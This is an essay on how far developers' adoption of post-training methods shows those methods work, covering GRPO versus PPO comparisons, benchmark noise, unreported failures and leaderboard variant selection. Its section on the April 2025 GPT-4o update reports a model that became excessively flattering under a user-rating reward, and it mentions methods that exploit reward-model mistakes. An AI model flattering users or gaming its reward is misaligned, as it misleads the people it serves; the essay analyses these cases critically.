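Timbers thinks that some changes in recipes owe more to fashion than to rigorous ablations. His example was Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier NVIDIA model that ended its RL training with a traditional RLHF stage. Such stages had gone out of fashion, he said, yet NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from this one. He gave no figures, and the gains show only that the stage was better than leaving it out. Still, they make it less likely that other developers dropped such stages because they didn't work.

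Status may also influence which methods developers use. Lambert said that people who use DPO "will be looked down upon", and that combining it with automatically checked answers would probably work but is "intellectually less appealing". These are one experienced researcher's impressions of his field, but such pressure could affect what developers choose, and perhaps even more what they write about.

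In a 1991 article on managerial fads and fashions, Eric Abrahamson argued that organisations often imitate one another when they are unsure what works, so inefficient techniques can spread and efficient ones can disappear. Some of the conditions he described exist in post-training, where careful tests are expensive and a few prominent companies attract most of the attention. A fashion can spread simply because nobody wants to look out of date, in which case a reader learns nothing about the method's quality from an additional adopter. The cascades that Banerjee and Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled are different, because they arise when people learn from earlier choices.

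It is hard to prove that a developer chose a method because it was fashionable, since the developer can usually name a technical advantage too. Conflicting choices at least show that adoption can't always settle which method is best. Timbers noted that the training recipes for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 change the temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are, in opposite directions during RL training. Each schedule may suit its own recipe, but they can't both be best for everyone.

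### Preference for in-house methods

Developers tend to keep using methods they already know. DeepSeek introduced GRPO and still uses it to train specialists, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports settings close to those in the company's earlier research. When Timbers asked how the Allen Institute got from Tülu 3 to the OLMo 2 model a month later, Lambert answered, "We just applied the recipe." Both developers already had working code, suitable settings and people who understood the method, so they would probably have kept it even if a rival had been slightly better.

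Sometimes a developer avoids a method because it wants to build its model's abilities in-house. Microsoft AI holds the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", and trained MAI-Thinking-1 without imitating other companies' models. It accepts that imitation is a faster way to acquire abilities, but argues that imitation makes models less steerable and robust. Its report also describes the training data as clean and fit for business use, which suggests a commercial reason too. Microsoft's choice not to use imitation is therefore poor evidence that imitation would have lowered the model's scores.

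None of these cases proves that a company kept an inferior method out of pride. Even so, an inventor's adoption of its own method is weaker evidence of effectiveness than a competitor's adoption of it. Xiaomi's researchers had strong reasons to use MOPD once they had developed it. DeepSeek already had a working alternative and had to build new software to switch, so its decision is better evidence that MOPD has some advantage, although it doesn't show which one.

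### What adoption for cost can show

Cost and ease are real merits, but a company that releases a model also has to be satisfied with how well it works. If Meta chose DPO partly because it was cheaper, it must still have considered a recipe containing DPO good enough for one of its most important models.

When a developer chooses a method that saves compute, the choice is weaker evidence of the method's quality if the saving is large. For example, a developer might be willing to use 10,000 GPU-hours to gain one point on its main benchmark. If using DPO instead of PPO would save it 30,000 GPU-hours, it should choose DPO unless it expects PPO to score more than three points higher. A reader can therefore infer from its choice of DPO only that it expected PPO to lead by no more than three points. DPO might be two points worse, equally good or better. If DPO saved 60,000 GPU-hours, the same choice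 would be compatible with an expected lead of up to six points.

The compute that DPO saves doesn't make it more effective at equal compute, since it may gain little from further training on the same pairs of answers.

The engineering work a method requires also differs between developers. A small group without RL software may save months of engineering by using DPO, while a company that already runs RL every day saves very little. Other groups in the small group's position can use its choice as evidence, but they can learn almost nothing from the company's decision to drop DPO.

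## Did widely adopted methods win when they were compared with alternatives?

GRPO is the most useful method to check because it spread widely after DeepSeek-R1 and several groups have compared it with PPO, the algorithm it simplified. GRPO clearly outperformed PPO when researchers left PPO on its usual settings. When DeepSeek changed one of those settings, PPO nearly matched GRPO. After ByteDance researchers made further fixes, PPO scored higher than GRPO. The published comparisons support the claim that GRPO needs less compute than PPO, but they are weak evidence that it performs better.

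### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

GRPO gives every token in answer i the same advantage, based on the answer's reward rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token from its value model's predictions of the reward still to come. If Vₜ is the prediction just before token t, and rₜ is the reward for that token, the change at that token is

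δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ.

The token's advantage adds up the changes from that point to the end of the answer:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

On a mathematics problem, only the last token gets a reward, so for every other token δ is the change in the value model's predicted reward. If the prediction is 0.5 before a token and 0.7 after it, δ is +0.2.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the later changes count. At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the change at that token. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus Vₜ. Setting λ to 1 uses the real outcome, but that outcome also depends on everything the model wrote afterwards, so the signal for any one token is noisy. A lower λ reduces the noise but relies more on a value model that may be wrong.

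The final reward reaches a token n places earlier with a weight of λⁿ:

| Distance from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 1 |

The usual setting for λ is 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces this value to research on video games and simulated robots, where rewards build up over time and noise is a bigger problem. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so with λ = 0.95 the final reward has almost no direct effect on most of those tokens.

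### DeepSeek's own comparison

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of PPO and GRPO in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The researchers tested a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO software, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. DeepSeek plots the results as curves and gives no scores in the text.

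Most of GRPO's lead over PPO in the first run came from a default setting that suited other problems. If the researchers had stopped after that run, they could have truthfully reported that GRPO far outperformed PPO on the same model and task. This kind of error tends to favour the new method, because researchers usually know their own method well and take the rival's settings from existing software.

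DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it is more practical. A team using PPO needs compute to find a good λ. It also has to train a value model, which is usually about as large as the model it helps to train and adds to the memory and compute needed for every run. Avoiding the value model is the better long-term reason to choose GRPO, because teams can start from a good λ that another team has published, but they have to train a value model every time they use PPO.

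DeepSeek's researchers also give two reasons for expecting PPO to struggle with long reasoning. First, PPO has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard when the model often revises what it wrote earlier. Second, PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token if the model moves too far from a reference copy of itself. A longer answer can collect a larger total penalty, which may discourage long answers. GRPO applies this penalty separately from the reward. The results DeepSeek describes concern λ, so they don't show how much either problem matters.

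The test is also small compared with the decision it supports. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, while the experiment covered one much smaller model and one set of problems. The experiment does show that PPO's poor result at the default setting was mostly a tuning problem.

### ByteDance repairs PPO

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance kept the value model and looked for what was wrong with it. Besides the low λ, they found a problem with copying a reward model to create the value model, as developers usually do. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. A value model copied from it therefore starts out with predictions that are too low early in the answer and rise as the answer gets longer, which makes the advantages of early tokens too high. In the experiments, answers became much shorter and less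 accurate soon after training began.

Their version, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

1. Before RL begins, the developer trains the value model on answers from a fixed copy of the main model, so that its predictions start out realistic.
2. During RL, the value model learns with λ = 1, while the main model's advantages use a lower λ, such as 0.95.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, and tested it on AIME. With the total length limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO scored 35.8%. PPO with the pretrained value model and λ = 1 throughout scored 29.4%. Lowering λ to 0.99 for the main model only raised the score to 41.9%.

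These results suggest that DeepSeek may not have found PPO's best settings either. Setting λ to 1 throughout brought PPO fairly close to GRPO in both companies' experiments, but in ByteDance's, PPO outperformed GRPO after one more adjustment. The models and test problems were different, so that adjustment might not have improved PPO as much in DeepSeek's experiment.

Yuan and colleagues report that, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. They call this a significant win under the same experimental conditions, but VC-PPO had a clear lead only on AIME. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%, and the two scored almost the same on programming contest problems. Most of the training data was mathematical, which may explain why the results differed between tests. The researchers tried four values of λ for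 the main model and three lengths of value-model training, but they report no similar search for GRPO. GRPO may therefore have had the same disadvantage here that PPO had in DeepSeek's first run.

The paper also reports that ByteDance used VC-PPO in an internal model that scored 74% on AIME. That model may have had a stronger base, more data and other changes to its recipe, so its score adds little to the better evidence from the Qwen experiment, in which the researchers ran both methods themselves.

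### Five points for PPO, sixty for VAPO

Six weeks later, another ByteDance paper reported a much larger improvement. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, add five further changes to those in VC-PPO. Their abstract claims a "direct comparison under identical experimental settings" with GRPO and DAPO, but it also describes the rivals' scores as previously reported. The table lists the scores from both ByteDance papers, all for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, and who produced them:

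| Method | Score | Who produced the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 | ByteDance, for *VAPO* |
| GRPO | 38.9 | ByteDance, for VC-PPO |
| GRPO | 47 | DeepSeek, quoted in both papers |
| VC-PPO | 48.8 | ByteDance, for VC-PPO |
| DAPO | 50 | DAPO's developers, quoted in *VAPO* |
| VAPO | 60.4 | ByteDance, for *VAPO* |

ByteDance's and DeepSeek's GRPO scores differ by eight points, although both teams started from the same model and used an algorithm with the same name. VC-PPO beats ByteDance's GRPO run by 9.9 points and DeepSeek's by 1.8. Yuan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has not released its training problems, so nobody outside the company can make a fair comparison with its run. For the same reason, VAPO and DeepSeek's GRPO can't have had identical settings.

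DAPO is a more reliable baseline than the ordinary PPO run, because its first author, Qiying Yu, also worked on VAPO and knew how to get good results from DAPO. The PPO run used λ = 0.95 and a value model copied from a reward model, the two faults that ByteDance had described six weeks earlier. The rise from 5 to 60 therefore mostly measures how badly those settings fail on long answers.

VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60% as many training steps. But each VAPO step also trains a value model, and the comparison counts steps instead of GPU-hours. If the value model added more than about 67% to the GPU-hours per step, VAPO would need more GPU-hours than DAPO to reach the same score. VAPO's final score is higher, but the published figures don't show that it's more effective at equal compute.

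The name "VAPO" also covers a lot of changes. The researchers removed them from the full method one at a time:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Training the value model before RL | 11 |
| Separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| λ that depends on the answer's length | 45 |
| Higher limit on how much a token's probability can rise | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | 53 |
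| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Sixteen answers to each question instead of one | 55 |

The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that separate VAPO from ordinary PPO, so these changes depend heavily on one another. The first three involve the value model or λ. DAPO already includes three of the other four, lacking only the extra imitation of correct answers. Without that imitation, VAPO scored 54, only four points above DAPO. The benefit of the value model could therefore be closer to four points than ten, but confirming this would require a DAPO run with the same extra imitation.

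Who runs a comparison seems to affect its result. DeepSeek introduced GRPO and concluded that it was the more practical choice, while ByteDance found that its own versions of PPO were better. MOPD also did better against mixed RL in its inventors' test than in the one by Xie and colleagues. The inventors may have chosen problems that suit their method and spent more time tuning it, without any dishonesty.

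### The largest comparison

Khatri and colleagues also tested their own recipe, ScaleRL, but they assembled it from other groups' methods and gave the alternatives far more computing than most studies do. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. The researchers fitted their curve to the results to estimate each recipe's ceiling.

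ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61, in a comparison with recipes based on DAPO, DeepSeek's GRPO, Mistral's Magistral, and MiniMax-M1. Training with the GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were running into the length limit.

The researchers took some steps to treat the rivals fairly. They tried several values for DAPO's upper limit on probability increases and found that the limit affected both the estimated ceiling and the speed of learning. They couldn't efficiently reproduce DAPO's way of replacing questions whose answers all earn the same reward, so they gave DAPO a larger batch, which they think helped it if anything. But they kept the limit in the GRPO recipe at 0.2, lower than the 0.26 they used for DAPO. A higher limit might have helped GRPO too, although it would have made the recipe more like DAPO.

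This study found GRPO unstable when training an 8-billion-parameter model with a particular limit on answer length. That doesn't mean that GRPO always fails at that compute scale. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a much larger model, on different chips, and Khatri and colleagues put that RL training at 100,000 GPU-hours.

The study also can't settle the dispute between DeepSeek and ByteDance, because it compares GRPO with its descendants, and none of the five recipes uses a value model. To find out whether a value model is worth the extra compute, somebody would have to train VAPO in the same long runs and count that compute.

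The study is more informative about which parts of a recipe matter. Starting from a simple recipe, the researchers found that some changes raised the ceiling:

- They replaced DAPO's training objective with either of two newer ones, CISPO and GSPO, which raised the ceiling by a large margin.
- They used more precise arithmetic in the final layer.
- They excluded questions on which every sampled answer earned the same reward.
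- They stopped reusing questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

Other choices, such as how the system divides work between writing answers and training on them, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. In the usual arrangement, the system generates a large batch of answers and then trains on it in several steps. In the faster one, called PipelineRL, the model writing the answers receives each update immediately, even if it is halfway through an answer. The paper's abstract lists this choice among those that mainly affect speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that change the ceiling.

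When they removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, almost all the differences in ceiling disappeared. Every version ended up within the margin of error of 0.02. Even DAPO's objective, which had looked much worse in the early recipe, reached a similar ceiling, although it learned less efficiently and needed more careful tuning. Ordinary settings now mattered more than the choice of objective:

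| Version of ScaleRL | Estimated ceiling | GPU-hours to half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Much larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

A larger batch and longer answers each raised the ceiling by 0.035, but with either change, training took more than four times as much compute to reach half of the total gain. A developer with enough compute could gain more from either change than from replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO.

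### Gains that disappear when retested

Many published comparisons are much smaller than these, and their results can depend on luck. The AIME 2024 math test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested recent reasoning models with the same software and settings. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which affects the tokens a model chooses. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on the smallest test sets.

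Suppose a new model and an existing one are equally good, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. If a researcher tests each model once, the new one will appear to win by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. With ten tests of each, it would lead by that much less than once in a thousand comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten tests, but the scores in the original papers were based on anywhere from one to 64.

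Accuracy also varied by up to 15 points with the model's sampling temperature, and by up to 8 points when the same model ran on five computing clusters with different hardware. If researchers copy a score from another paper instead of rerunning the test, any of these differences can look like an effect of the training method.

Several small models trained with RL did particularly poorly in the retest. Their developers had used methods such as GRPO to try to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the improvements were no larger than the chance variation in the starting model's scores. Models trained with RL also did notably worse on AIME 2025, a newer set of questions, which suggests that their developers had fitted them too closely to the older set. The improvements from SFT were more consistent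 across tests.

A model that already imitates R1 may have less to gain from more RL, so these findings don't mean that RL fails in general. Models trained with RL directly from a base model improved more, and one of them, OpenReasoner-Zero, was a consistent exception to the disappointing results. According to *VAPO*, OpenReasoner-Zero's developers used PPO with a value model and the equivalent of λ = 1. This is another sign that PPO works well enough with suitable settings, though one model can't show that PPO is better than GRPO.

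Random variation also can't explain the largest effects. R1-Zero improved far too much during RL for that. VAPO's score is an average over 32 attempts, so luck on a single attempt can't account for its ten-point lead over DAPO. VAPO's developers also repeated the training three times, and the score peaked at 60 or 61 each time. But they chose those peaks using the same 30 AIME questions, and ten points is only three questions. A test on newer problems would better show whether the lead is real.

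The Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 recipes use opposite temperature schedules, but Timbers gave no results for either in the Interconnects conversation. The best temperature for testing a model may depend on how its developers trained it, so testing at a single temperature could favour one schedule. A fair comparison would train each model with both schedules and test every version at its own best temperature.

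### Tasks without a checkable answer

All the tests of GRPO described so far use tasks with clear right answers, mostly mathematics problems. Methods are relatively easy to compare on such tasks, because a program can mark the answers and two teams can agree on what counts as an improvement. But DeepSeek also used GRPO to make R1 more helpful and safer on general queries, a much wider range of tasks than these tests cover.

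Success is harder to measure on those tasks. A model can get a perfect score on a test of dangerous requests by refusing everything, so researchers also have to check whether it still helps with reasonable ones. A new training method may improve one score and lower the other. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much a developer values each score, so two developers could make different choices from the same results.

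Scoring is also less reliable, partly because people disagree about what makes an answer helpful. And if researchers use the same reward model for training and testing, a method that is better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes will appear more effective. GRPO could beat PPO in such a test simply by finding those mistakes faster, so a fair comparison needs judges that were not used to train either model.

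## Why do dropped methods go unreported, and how does that distort the record?

A company that abandons a training method usually has little reason to tell anyone. The result won't help sell its model, writing it up takes staff time and computing, and a rival that reads it can avoid the same mistake. Readers therefore see many of the methods that developers kept but few of those they dropped. This makes new methods look more successful than they are, although some conclusions hold despite the missing reports.

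### The value of a rival's mistake

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) uses an economic model to explain why firms keep quiet about research that led nowhere. In the model, two firms race for the same discoveries. Both start on a risky project, such as a new type of drug, that may turn out to be a dead end. A second project is worth less but is certain to work eventually. The first firm to finish a project takes the whole reward. A success is public because the winner has to patent or publish it, but neither firm can see what the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

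The working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu (2013), sets out what the firms do:

1. One firm discovers that the risky project is a dead end. It says nothing and moves to the safe project.
2. Its rival keeps working on the dead end, so the first firm has the safe project to itself for a while.
3. The rival eventually finds the dead end too, repeating work that the first firm has already done.

Silence also does harm when the risky project is good. The weaker firm knows that a success by its rival would be public, so the longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects that the rival has found a dead end and moved on. After a time t without news, it puts the probability that the project is good at

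p(t) = p₀ / (1 + (1 − p₀)λt),

where p₀ is the probability at the start and λ is the rate at which the stronger firm gets results. In an example with numbers from the drug industry, p₀ is about 17% and λ is 0.065 a month. After 36 months of silence the probability is down to about 6%, and the weaker firm gives up, even if the project is good and the stronger firm simply hasn't finished.

In the same example, the two firms together put 14.9 years of research into risky projects for every successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared what they knew. Secrecy destroys about 12% of the total value of the research, even if the safe project is worth only one dollar more than it costs. Without the safe project to compete for, a firm would gain nothing by keeping its rival uninformed. A gain of one dollar is enough to make silence the better choice, and the rival then wastes as much work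 as it would if the gain were larger.

The law doesn't correct this underreporting. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki point out in *Rewarding Failure* that intellectual property law rewards successful research, while people generally treat failed research as a waste, even though it produces information that would improve other firms' chances.

Post-training partly fits the model of firms hiding failures from rivals. Developers work by trial and error, the trials are expensive, and a developer gains something when a competitor wastes a month. But a developer earns money from its AI model, not from a patent on the training method, so it can also hide the methods that worked. A training method also rarely fails for everyone, since its results can depend on the AI model, the data and the settings. A rival therefore learns less from hearing that a method failed elsewhere than a drug company learns from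 hearing that a compound is toxic, so keeping the failure secret is less valuable. Some developers have published failures anyway, so competition can't be their only concern.

### The cost of a convincing negative result

A developer can drop a method after one disappointing run, because it only has to decide where to spend its next GPU-hours. To convince outsiders that the method doesn't work, it would also have to rule out poor settings, faulty code and bad luck.

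Suppose a developer loses interest in a method after one run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of the ablation runs by Khatri and colleagues. Trying five settings with three random seeds each would then take another 240,000 GPU-hours, for a method the developer doesn't intend to use.

The extra work matters because an accurate score can support a false conclusion. Ordinary PPO did very badly on long reasoning until Yuan and colleagues fixed it. A developer that stopped after the first run and accurately reported the failure would still have misled its readers about PPO.

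*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, by TAIRC, a group that works on standards for AI evaluation, lists what a credible report of a failure should contain. The list is meant for tests of finished models, but most of it applies to training too. The report should give the exact claim under test, the model version, the data, the baseline, the number of repeated runs and the uncertainty. It should also say whether the failure was general or confined to some tasks, which other explanations the team checked, and what the team changed as a result. TAIRC separates a negative result, which answers a question with sound evidence, from an invalid one, where the test was too weak to answer anything. Many of the runs that lead a developer to drop a method probably fall between the two, with enough evidence for an internal decision but too little for a paper.

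### Publication policies and transparency scores

Some companies also restrict what their researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. They said the company was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. A policy like this delays reports of both successes and failures, but the successes are more likely to be published eventually, because researchers still want to publish them after six months and may never have drafted a paper about the failures.

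*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024, partly because 55 of the indicators were new and several old ones had been made stricter. Three indicators cover training methods: whether a company discloses all the stages of development, whether it explains the objective of each stage, and whether it releases code that lets others train the model. Roughly half the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions, and only IBM released the code.

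None of the 100 indicators covers methods that a company tried and dropped, so a company could get full marks without mentioning a failed experiment. IBM, which had the highest score at 95, disclosed that it spent about $2 million on post-training and post-training experiments for one of its Granite models, but readers can't tell from that figure which experiments failed.

Competition doesn't determine how open a company is. IBM earned every point on the 34 indicators about how companies build their models, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the companies' own choices explain much of the difference. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. They may have less to lose by explaining their methods than companies that compete to have the most capable model, though 13 companies are too few to test that.

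Outsiders can't make up for the missing information by studying the models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe commercial secrecy as a growing obstacle to research. A product such as ChatGPT combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so researchers can't tell which part caused the behaviour they observe. They can avoid that problem if the company releases the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But a method that a developer dropped early played no part in training the released model, so even the weights may hold no trace of it.

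### Disclosure after a public failure

Sometimes a failure is so visible that the developer has to explain it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and published an explanation of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. According to OpenAI, one was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had "looked beneficial individually", but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

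Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the ratings then count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal still scores the honest one 0.2 higher.

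OpenAI had some warning about the model. Before a launch, experienced staff try out a new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI describing these checks as a way to catch problems that automated tests miss. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had preferred it in A/B tests, which give two groups different versions.

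This account is good evidence that the combination of changes did harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone. OpenAI called the account an early assessment, did not publish a test with only the ratings removed, and still described the ratings as often useful. It withdrew the whole update, which does not show that it stopped using the ratings as a training signal.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes OpenAI as writing that "we're always experimenting with new signals". Outsiders would probably never have heard about this signal if the update had gone well. Public failures therefore skew the record toward methods that did obvious damage in a popular product, while a method that took a month of work and improved nothing stays private.

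### What the missing reports distort

The earlier example can illustrate the effect of leaving dropped methods unreported. Of 100 new methods, 20 are better than the ones they would replace. The developers adopt 32, of which 16 are better, and drop the other 68. Suppose they report every adoption but only one in 20 of the methods they drop.

| | Methods tried | Methods reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, better | 16 | 16 |
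| Adopted, not better | 16 | 16 |
| Dropped, better | 4 | 0.2 |
| Dropped, not better | 64 | 3.2 |
| Total | 100 | about 35 |

Only 20% of the new methods were better, and developers adopted 32%. But a reader sees 32 adoptions and about three failures, so if they count every adoption as a success, new methods seem to work 90% of the time. A more careful reader, who knows that half of the adopted methods are no improvement, would still conclude that about 46% of new methods are better.

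The missing reports don't change the 50% chance that an adopted method is better. That figure concerns only the 32 adopted methods, and all of them are on record. But a reader who wants to work it out needs a starting probability, and may take it from the published record. With the likelihood ratio of 4 from the earlier example, the results are very different:

| Starting probability that a new method is better | Source of that figure | Probability after a report of adoption |
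|---|---|---|
| 20% | All 100 methods | 50% |
| 46% | Published record, read carefully | 77% |
| 90% | Published record, counting every adoption as a success | 97% |

The 50% also depends on developers reporting good and bad adoptions equally often. If they kept half of their 16 best methods secret to stay ahead and reported the rest, readers would see 24 adoptions, of which only eight, or 33%, were better. So although hiding failures makes new methods in general look too good, hiding successes can leave the published methods worse on average than all the methods developers adopted.

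Counting adopters has a similar weakness. Suppose four developers test a method independently and all report adopting it. If each adopts 80% of better methods and 20% of others, the four reports together multiply the odds that the method is better by 256. Suppose also that four other developers run the same test, drop the method and say nothing. Each rejection counts against the method as much as an adoption counts for it, so the eight results cancel out, but a reader who knows only about the adopters would be almost certain that the method is better.

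### Risky methods

In a 2003 article, the management researcher Jerker Denrell argued that people overrate risky practices because they mostly observe the firms that survived them. People can overrate training methods with highly variable results for a similar reason.

Suppose ten developers try a risky method. It raises the score by six points for five of them and lowers it by six for the other five, who drop it without reporting their results. Ten more developers try a cautious method that adds one point every time, and all of them report it. The published record shows a gain of six points for the risky method and one point for the cautious one, although the risky method's true average gain is zero. Each developer reported its own result correctly, but the next developer to try the risky method can't expect to gain six points.

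Trying the risky method may still be sensible. A developer can throw away a bad training run and go back to its previous model, whereas a bankrupt firm can't start again. If all ten developers do this, half gain six points and half gain nothing, for an average gain of three points before the cost of the wasted runs. The published figure is still twice that average. A newcomer would need to know how many others had failed before deciding whether it could afford to try.

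### The best of many variants

Unreported failures can also distort the results of methods that are reported. A developer normally tries many versions with different settings and publishes the one that scored best.

Suppose it tests 20 versions of a new method, none of which improves the model at all. Each measured score has a standard error of one point, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Some versions will look better than the old method and others worse, and the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better on average. The more versions the developer tries, the larger this imaginary gain becomes:

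| Useless versions tested | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points |

The apparent gain from picking the best version grows in proportion to the standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that single scores on small mathematics tests varied by at least five points from one random seed to the next. With a standard error of five points, the best of 20 useless versions would look more than nine points better.

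Choosing the best version is still a good way to build a model if the versions really differ. Suppose true quality and measurement error each vary by about one point. The best of 20 versions will then look about 2.6 points better than average, and on average half of that gain will be real. The developer can estimate the real gain by testing the chosen version again on new questions, because the luck from the first test won't carry over. Without a second test, readers need to know how many versions the developer tried, and few reports include that number.

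*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies selecting variants in this way on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Some companies could test several unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Developers often finish training with several candidates that differ in post-training or settings, so a ranking like this can influence which recipe they release.

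The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so they ran a small experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

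The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only come from chance or a flaw in the ranking. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high by chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance alone, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much users liked them.

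How much a company could gain in practice is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and their paper reports gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. These results are inconsistent, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the size of the effect depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this would fade as new users voted. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, likewise found negligible differences among 50 identical submissions.

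The two sides disagree mainly about how much scores vary between variants. Scores would have to vary by about 65 points for the best of ten to gain 100, but by only about five for the best of 50 to gain 11. Scores for identical models with thousands of votes each should vary by close to the lower figure, but different models can vary more, and Arena's reply about identical submissions doesn't cover them. Most of the researchers who led the study worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, while Arena was defending its own product. The private testing is better established than its effect on the scores.

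New votes remove luck from a score, but they don't show whether the winning variant is better at anything besides winning votes. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised for the ranking. The ordinary version, which users could download, did much worse when Meta entered it later.

### How large the bias was for antidepressants

Nobody can measure how far unreported failures distort the record of post-training, because the failures are missing from it. One of the few cases where researchers recovered unreported failures comes from medicine. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must register trials with the FDA in advance to use them in an application to sell a drug, so its files included the trials that had failed.

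| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials to be positive. Selective publication also made the drugs' effect look about a third larger than it was, though each drug still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

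Counting missing papers would not have revealed the problem with the 11 trials that were published as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgment. The closest equivalent in post-training is a report that presents the best of many results as though it were the only one.

Model training has no comparable register. Developers don't have to record their experiments in advance, and no regulator holds the results of failed ones. The 90% success rate in the example of 100 methods therefore illustrates how the distortion works, but it isn't an estimate of its size. The distortion could be larger or smaller in post-training than in medicine.

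The problem seems to extend beyond medicine. TAIRC cites a 2024 review of research that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of the papers that claimed to beat conventional methods, 79% used a weak version of those methods for comparison. The reviewers also found signs that researchers had left out unfavourable results.

### The case for publishing failures

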